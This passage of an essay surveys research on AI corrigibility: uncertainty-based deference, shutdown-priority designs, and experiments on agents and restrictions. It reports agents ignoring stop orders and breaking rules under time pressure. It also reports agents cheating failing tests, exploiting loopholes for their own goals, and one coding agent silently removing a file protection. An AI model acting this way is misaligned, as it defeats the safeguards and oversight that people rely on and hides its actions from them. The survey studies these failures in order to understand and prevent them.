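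On this view, the two remaining difficulties could be serious, but neither is specific to agents that defer because they are uncertain. The designers may get the prior wrong, which could happen under almost any approach to alignment. An agent that stops to examine its doubts may also lose out to one that doesn't, because competition will tend to make developers select systems that get results, and a system can be very effective without having accurate beliefs about its own limits.

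The trouble with this defence is that many researchers wanted corrigibility as insurance against a wrong prior. They doubt that anyone will soon write a learning rule that would give the right answer even with unlimited data, and they hoped that being able to shut an agent down would let people manage without one. People need the off switch mainly when the prior is wrong, and in that case greater intelligence may not help, because the agent judges its mistakes about the objective by the same faulty rule. It could have accurate beliefs about everything else and still not detect that it is wrong about the objective.

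The value of obedience as a safeguard against a wrongly learned objective depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose that always obeying yields 0.8, acting on a correctly learned objective yields 1, and acting on a wrongly learned one yields −50. If the chance of having learned the wrong objective is *w*, acting on the learned objective yields 1 − 51*w* on average, so obedience is better whenever *w* is more than about 0.4%. Someone could therefore think that the agent has very probably learned the right objective and still want it to obey.

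Uncertainty could also be useful as a stopgap. Agents may take a long time to learn everything they can, and research on human psychology might advance quickly enough for designers to give each new generation of systems a good enough prior. But existing agents would also have to accept a better prior when researchers find one, and, as Arbital argues, they may have a reason to resist it.

### Why more data may not help

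When the robot was learning whether Alice preferred coffee or tea, it knew that she ordered her preferred drink 80% of the time. Suppose it doesn't know this and sees her order coffee 80% of the time. She may want coffee and order the wrong drink 20% of the time, or want tea and order the wrong drink 80% of the time. Both explanations assign the same probability to every order, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. If the robot initially gives the tea explanation a probability of 0.7, it will bring her tea however many times she orders coffee.

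Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which is how the person turns wants into actions. A robot can observe only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). They prove that even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function is compatible with that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

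| What the person might want | How the person would have to choose |
|---|---|
| What we would ordinarily say they want | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| The exact opposite | Fairly badly, in exactly the opposite way |
| To perform each action they perform, for its own sake | Always taking the most rewarding next action |
| Nothing at all | Behaving the same way whatever the reward |

Asking people what they want doesn't remove the ambiguity, because their answers are also behaviour. Someone who systematically acted against their own wishes might also describe those wishes wrongly.

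Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this standard, a person's values and their opposite are almost equally simple, since a program can convert one explanation into the other by reversing both the reward function and the planner. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are about as simple as any can be, because every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour and these add very little to it.

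A realistic explanation has to contain much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the amounts people offered for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation must specify how large this effect is for chocolate and for wine. Suppose the realistic explanation needs 100 bits more than one of the degenerate ones. Under the standard simplicity prior, in which each extra bit halves the probability, the odds against the realistic explanation start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, so further observation doesn't change the odds.

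This affects what the robot does as well as what it believes. Without some assumption about how people choose, any policy the robot adopts has a regret (the reward it forgoes) of at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

The claim that realistic explanations are much more complex rests on an informal argument, not a proof. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest program. The results show that learning human values requires something beyond behaviour and a preference for simplicity, not that it is impossible.

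People seem to have this extra ingredient, because they constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The assumption that people order what they want more often than not would settle the question about Alice. The noisily rational human is a stronger assumption of this kind, but it can mislead a robot when people make the same mistake repeatedly. The robot might decide that someone who always leaves home too late for the train prefers to miss it.

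So besides excluding nothing, as Russell requires, a prior has to give suitable weights to explanations that behaviour can't distinguish. A robot with unsuitable weights may never become certain of the wrong objective, but its remaining uncertainty doesn't protect people. Nothing people do can resolve that uncertainty, so the robot has no reason to consult them and acts on the weighted average of the objectives it considers possible.

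### Making a robot easier to correct

A robot may infer too little from evidence that could correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a July 2026 paper by Lazarski and Fisac, illustrates this with a human and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human will add one block, and then the robot will add another. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block is worth +1 and each misplaced block −1.

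Suppose the human wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives this only a 20% chance. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she is working as if she were alone. Someone who wanted one block at the side and one on top would be equally likely to start with either, so her move is only twice as likely if she wants both at the side. The robot's probability for that shape rises from 20% to 33%, and it puts its own block on top. If she had started on top, it would have put its block at the side, so it builds the wrong shape whichever first move she makes. The same thing happens whenever the robot's prior for the shape she wants is below one in three.

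Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that expects the human to choose her move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted one block in each position would do better to start on top, because that would leave no doubt, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean that she wants both there. If she is perfectly rational, the robot's probability for the right shape goes to 1 from any nonzero prior. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this method gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no value.

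This makes the robot much easier to correct, but doesn't make its deference last longer, because the method still depends on uncertainty that disappears after one move. It also assumes that the human's true goal is on the robot's list and that she is almost perfectly rational. If she wants a third shape that the robot hasn't considered, she has no way to signal it, and the robot may confidently build one of the other two.

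### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Designers who want an agent to keep deferring to humans however much it learns can make deference one of its objectives. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, and Nayebi chooses the weights so that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait.

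For example, suppose the task score ranges from −10 to +10 with a weight of 1, and the weights on waiting, truth and avoiding irreversible effects are 43, 22 and 21. An agent that acts without approval gets −1 for waiting instead of +1, which loses it 86 points. Even the largest possible improvements in truth, side effects and the task would add only 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points, and acting can't gain points for the switch because waiting already leaves it working. The agent therefore waits even if it is certain that its plan is worth +10, and the calculation doesn't depend on any uncertainty about what people want.

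The agent must instead measure its safety objectives accurately. Nayebi shows that if an agent learns the five scores imperfectly, the chance of a safety failure in a single round is at most a constant times the overall error. The constant is about 2.3 with these weights, so an error of 0.01 allows failures in up to 2.3% of rounds. But the error is set by the worst mistake in any situation, and a reversed sign on the score for waiting would make the guarantee useless. Designers could still gain a lot from the change, because waiting for approval is much easier to specify and check than everything people value.

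Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds needs much stronger conditions. Each safety margin has to exceed a term that grows as the agent values future rewards more. That term is also proportional to the sum of all five weighted maximum scores, while the smallest margin can't exceed the fourth-largest weight. The conditions can therefore hold only if the agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so the theorem wouldn't cover an agent that makes long plans.

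An agent that waits for approval can also do harm if people approve harmful plans. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to humans implies the other. He adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to guarantee benefit as well.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown strict priority, which avoids having to choose weights. They keep uncertainty for the agent's task but not for the shutdown instruction.

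They also recommend building the priority in, because an agent may learn the wrong lesson from examples. Suppose people want the agent to stay on in 70% of the training examples and to shut down in the other 30%, but the data doesn't record which instruction they gave. The agent may learn that people generally prefer it to stay on, and then resist shutdown. Even with the priority built in, people must give the shutdown instruction correctly, and shutting down must be safe in the circumstances. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, can switch off safely if a qualified pilot is there to take over. A rule such as "do not kill" would be much harder to give strict priority, because driving a car always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that applied the rule literally would never drive.

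Another approach is to train agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths, though they can still prefer one future to another of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown just to gain more time, even if it is certain of its objective. Thorstad examines work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents this way, developing a proposal by Thornley.

Thorstad objects that this can make an agent much less useful. In one small grid world, an agent collects coins for two steps unless it extends the game to five. An ordinary agent extends the game if it can collect more coins that way, while an indifferent agent does so only half the time. If the short game yielded 1 coin and the long one 100, the indifferent agent would average 50.5. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax and thinks the case for accepting it is still weak. To justify it, researchers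 would need better evidence that agents would ignore clear requests to shut down when catastrophe was likely.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to avoid this loss by changing how the agent earns reward from its original goal. The agent first gains the ability to refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, without losing anything. Its reward for each action is then its prediction of how well it would do by its original goal if it refused all updates. It receives this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose the agent can go straight to its target or take a detour that prevents people from asking it to shut down.

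| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 6 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

After the change, the agent does best to go straight to its target and accept updates. It receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action and doesn't care about later rewards, so it has no reason to protect its goal. Hudson proves that, until someone first requests an update, the agent performs as well on its original goal as it would have without the change.

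Hudson points out that the off-switch game requires an agent that is trying to serve human preferences, and that nobody yet knows how to build one. The transformation works for almost any goal, including a mistaken one, as long as the goal doesn't include keeping itself unchanged. Carey's faulty robot would still overestimate the value of the risky course and so start on it, but it would earn the bonus by accepting a shutdown.

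The transformation requires the agent to pursue the modified reward as intended, and every other way of blocking updates must involve at least a small loss. Carey's compensation for shutdown depended on a similar condition. If blocking the updates happened to help the agent with its task, the agent might block them for that reason. Hudson also relies on the original goal to make the agent keep people well informed, so an agent with a bad goal might accept every correction but do little to help people notice that one is needed.

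## How trained language models interpret restrictions

Hudson's method, like most of the proposals for uncertain agents, assumes that designers can choose what an agent pursues. Most AI agents run on large language models, which developers don't program with a list of possible objectives and a probability for each. They train a network to predict text, then adjust it to produce responses that people or other models rate highly. This training doesn't require the network to calculate the chance of harm when it is given a rule. It may have learned to respond as if it did, since its training text includes many examples of people working out why somebody put up a notice. If it hasn't, developers have to ask for such reasoning in the model's instructions.

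Telling a model to follow a decision rule is not very reliable. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), researchers gave an explicit decision rule to three language models playing poker. This did not reliably bring any model's play closer to the rule than other prompts did. One model seemed to know the rule but misapplied it, while another applied it to poor estimates of its chances. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests whether agents follow a user's rule when they operate a computer or a robot. GPT-6 Astra answered at least 97% of questions about the rules correctly before acting, but in 53–69% of cases overall, agents identified the rule and then failed to carry it out. A model told to work out the expected value of breaking a rule could fail in the same ways.

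### An assistance game in Minecraft

The largest direct implementation of the formal approach is *AssistanceZero*, which trains an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. They share a reward of +1 for every block that either of them correctly places or removes and −1 for every mistake. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types (counting air), so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

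A neural network estimates how likely each block type is at each position, based on everything both players have done so far, because no computer could keep a separate probability for each goal. It also predicts the person's next action. The assistant then simulates possible sequences of moves and uses these predictions to score them. If the network gives stone an 80% chance at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 on average. At 40%, it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait or do something else.

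Separating prediction from action was essential. A standard learning algorithm had to learn both from the reward alone, and because most of its early guesses were wrong, it learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra tuning, its assistant built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero.

The researchers also needed a simulated person to train the assistant with. Two candidates chose approximately optimal moves, and one of these was close to the noisily rational human. Both predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best candidates combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions. This is a reason for caution about the theorems on deference, many of which assume noisily rational humans.

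The researchers then compared their assistant with two others whose training resembled the early stages of training a language model. The results with the simulated person were as follows.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
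| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

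In the Minecraft study, a correction served as evidence of what real people wanted, among a very large set of possible goals. But the people could only move, place blocks and break them, and couldn't forbid anything or switch the assistant off. The study therefore tests how well the assistant infers a goal, not whether it would accept a veto. The researchers also didn't compare their method with full training on human feedback, which is hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. They suggest that developers could train language models in a similar game, with messages as moves and a hidden description of the user's task as the goal. Such a model would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, which training that rates one response at a time tends to discourage.

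### What developers tell their models about rules

For now, developers mostly convey the purpose of rules in words. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. When Anthropic published the document, it said it explains the reasons behind its intentions because it thinks doing so is more likely to produce good values.

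Under its constitution, Claude should interpret restrictions much as the designers of a Bayesian robot would want the robot to. For example, an airline might tell its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. The instruction looks odd, but a new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow it. Claude should likewise follow unusual instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason, but give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do.

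Anthropic's guidance is more cautious about safeguards that block a task. Anthropic warns Claude that long tasks will involve failed tests, denied permissions and slow confirmation steps, and asks it to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply. Anthropic considers it much better for Claude to report that the task can't be done as specified than to get around the safeguard. This addresses the problem of an agent that considers many ways past a rule and picks one whose harm it has underestimated.

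OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, puts more weight on who gave an instruction. OpenAI describes its core as a "Chain of Command" that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Models should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions with higher authority. When instructions leave details open, an agent should fill them in itself while carefully controlling its real-world side effects. A user's wish to finish a task therefore doesn't outrank a developer's restriction, however useful finishing would be. This scheme resembles the proposals to give some instructions strict priority, although the model still has to work out what each instruction covers.

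Both companies therefore rely on how the model interprets a text, and models interpret text differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used five open-source models as a panel to interpret 56 rules adapted from Claude's earlier guidelines. The models had different default leanings, even when the rules were clearly worded.

### When a rule stands in the way of a task

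Guidance describes how developers hope a model will behave. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude continued past a restriction when it should have stopped. Controlled experiments can show how often this happens and what makes it more or less frequent.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to check the free disk space on a server. When they connected, they saw a notice that automated access was prohibited because this was a production system, but the notice didn't block them. In a first experiment with 12 runs, every agent withdrew, while all the API models completed the task when there was no notice. In a larger experiment with five models, two withdrew every time, two withdrew in 55–75% of runs, and the fifth mostly didn't engage with the notice.

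When the agents were told that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o proceeded in four runs out of five, but GPT-4o mini and the coding agent Claude Code still withdrew. Munirathinam considers GPT-4o's response arguably correct. The theory supports this view if the claim of authorisation is credible, because the owner's permission is good evidence that the notice doesn't cover this case.

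Stopping an agent partway through a task was harder. Two OpenAI models were ordered to halt while checking a server's health, and they didn't stop in any of the 40 runs. When the order appeared at the end of a command's output, the agents never mentioned it. When it appeared in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. These are older models, but the difference between noticing an order and obeying it is the same one Neth found between listening and deferring.

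Newer models also break rules when they can't finish a task otherwise. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a rule. In one, an agent had to bring a record store under its size limit, but after it had deleted everything it was allowed to, only records under a legal hold were left. It could always stop and report the problem. The researchers varied whether the agent received extra instructions to keep going until the task was done, and how a scripted user responded along the way. The table gives the results for three open-weights models, with 144 runs in each row.

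| Extra push to finish | User | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 38.9% |
| Yes | None | 68.8% |
| Yes | Expresses trust and tells the agent to continue | 65.3% |
| Yes | Asks whether the agent is confident, and why | 41.7% |

A fourth, commercial model never broke a rule without the extra push but did so in 27.1% of runs with it. Lee and colleagues point out that a common kind of safety training may make such violations more likely. It teaches models to put the user's instructions above anything they read in documents. This protects them from malicious text, but in these tasks the documents contained the legitimate rules.

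Agents seem to have difficulty stopping even when they have permission. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), researchers told 13 agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task and that continuing wrongly would earn nothing. Twelve still stopped correctly less than half the time. Giving one agent an explicit rule about when to stop made it 42 points less accurate in cases where it should have continued and did not clearly improve its accuracy where it should have stopped.

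At least some violations come from ambiguity about which instruction takes priority, and designers can easily remove it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification. Five models cheated in 88% of the relevant runs, while two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. After the researchers added one sentence saying which had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

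### Giving the reason for a restriction

Unlike these experiments, *Trilemma* (2026), a small study, varied the reason behind a restriction while keeping the restriction itself the same. An agent learns in confidence why Alice avoids working with Bob. Her reason was repeated harassment in some runs, Bob's laugh and humming in others, and his French accent in others. When Alice objected to the accent as strongly as she had to the harassment, the agent questioned the reason's legitimacy in every run. The difference between these runs and the harassment runs was whether the agent still treated Alice's threat to quit as binding.

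This suggests that models consider whether a reason is a good one. However, there were only eight runs for each reason, on two models. The agent may also have been following the judgment of Alice's confidants, who supported her over the harassment but disputed the complaint about the accent.

Advice to give a model reasons for its restrictions often rests on research about people. *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends stating a rationale with every rule because people comply more consistently with rules they understand. Training provides some more direct evidence. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that training a model on examples of good behaviour was often insufficient, and that its best methods also taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others. That evidence concerns good conduct in general, though, and an explanation may help less in a prompt than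 it does during training.

A stated reason can also weaken a restriction, because an agent may assume it is the only reason. If the hospital's notice mentions sleeping patients but not an infection risk, a robot that finds the beds empty may go through. A notice that gave no reason would have been safer in that case.

### Why the behaviour doesn't reveal the reasoning

An agent that stops at a notice may have inferred what the notice's author wanted. It may equally have learned that stopping at such notices earns approval, or it may be treating the notice as the start of a familiar kind of text in which people comply. A robot that is certain of its objective can choose the same route as one that is uncertain, so an observer can't tell from a single choice which explanation is correct.

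Models' responses to penalties are ambiguous in the same way. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required them to buy from certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Ten models complied every time when the prompt only stated the requirement. When it added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4.

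Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the fine turned a prohibition into a cost-benefit calculation. An agent that is certain of its objective and sees a restriction as an expense would reason this way. But a small fine is also evidence that the state doesn't think uncertified suppliers do serious harm, since it would probably have set a larger fine if it did. An agent trying to infer the law's purpose could therefore also become more willing to break it.

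Some interventions help separate the explanations because they change behaviour without changing the evidence. Lee and colleagues asked agents to keep notes on their actions and the basis for each decision. With no user present, violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4%. Apart from a hint that somebody might read them, the notes gave the agents no new evidence about what anyone wanted, so an ideal Bayesian agent would have behaved the same with or without them. One model, however, wrote the notes in every run and broke the rules exactly as often as before.

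*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studied models that had to decide which items a policy allowed them to release. A model that had correctly released one item was more likely to release a similar one that the policy protected. When the researchers changed only the model's record of its earlier decision, its later decision tended to change too, so the model was partly copying the recorded one. Marking each item with its status removed at least 87% of the effect.

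*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates obedience to a rule from concern about harm, which usually lead to the same action. Its 270 scenarios include an approval requirement that, if followed, lets an absent third party suffer a loss. An agent could prevent the loss by openly breaking the requirement, and would gain nothing by doing so. The models' restraint depended on the rule rather than on which action would do less harm. This counts against the idea that they obey rules only because they expect breaches to do harm, although an agent might think that whoever wrote the requirement had foreseen such losses.

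Agents' own explanations are also evidence, but limited evidence, because recognising what a restriction protects may not affect a model's choice. In 96% of the violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the model mentioned the regulation it was breaking, so most weren't oversights. In a follow-up to some security incidents, Anthropic found that a Claude model could acknowledge a greater possibility of real harm and still continue with its assigned exercise.

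A better test would vary how selective the rule-maker is. Agents could learn that one hospital forbids 10% of harmless shortcuts and another forbids 50%, with everything else the same. With the values used earlier for the ward, an agent that treats rules as evidence should obey the first hospital's rule and break the second's, while an agent that obeys out of habit would obey both.

### Permission that nobody gave

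Inferring intent can also lead an agent to disregard a restriction. If the agent finds evidence that people want the task finished, it may conclude that they would excuse a breach.

In the hospital, the rule against the shortcut raised the robot's estimate of the odds of harm to 8 to 9, and the robot would break the rule if the odds fell below 1 to 5. Suppose a nurse now says, "Please make sure this gets there tonight." If the robot thinks she would be 4.5 times as likely to say this when the ward is safe to cross, her request lowers the odds to just under 1 to 5, and the robot takes the shortcut. But if she says it about every delivery and knows nothing about the ward, the correct ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 8 to 9 and the robot should still take the corridor.

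Urgency had roughly this effect in the purchasing study. With a neutrally worded regulation and a small fine, mentioning a deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in all 12 models. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one of them. A deadline makes certified suppliers less convenient, but it isn't evidence that the state has made an exception. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that agents under time pressure gradually began to describe a strict constraint as a negotiable guideline. Without the pressure, they refused when they met the same obstacle and explained that no permitted option was available.

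General encouragement can have the same result. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) examines an agent whose instructions told it to be resourceful before asking for help. Its operator had also told it not to install a particular tool, and it had acknowledged this. After receiving ordinary forwarded material that made the general instruction more prominent, the agent treated the prohibition as out of date. The two instructions did conflict, and the system had no rule for which took priority.

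In these cases, the agent may have been trying to serve its user and misjudged what the user would accept. An agent with a competing goal can exploit ambiguity deliberately. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models a goal of their own, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible, and then an ambiguous request that conflicted with it. Some models chose the reading that suited their goal. To do that, a model has to work out what the user meant and see that the wording allows something else, so a model that understands the user's intent may still not act on it.

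Models can also treat permission for one step as permission for others. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a coding agent that a user had told to go ahead with a large set of changes. One of the files was protected. The agent recognised the protection, removed it, made its edit and never told the user, although the user had approved only the changes, not the removal of any safeguard. In another example, an agent with similar approval met the same kind of block and stopped. It explained what it would have changed and offered to prepare the edit for someone authorised to make it.
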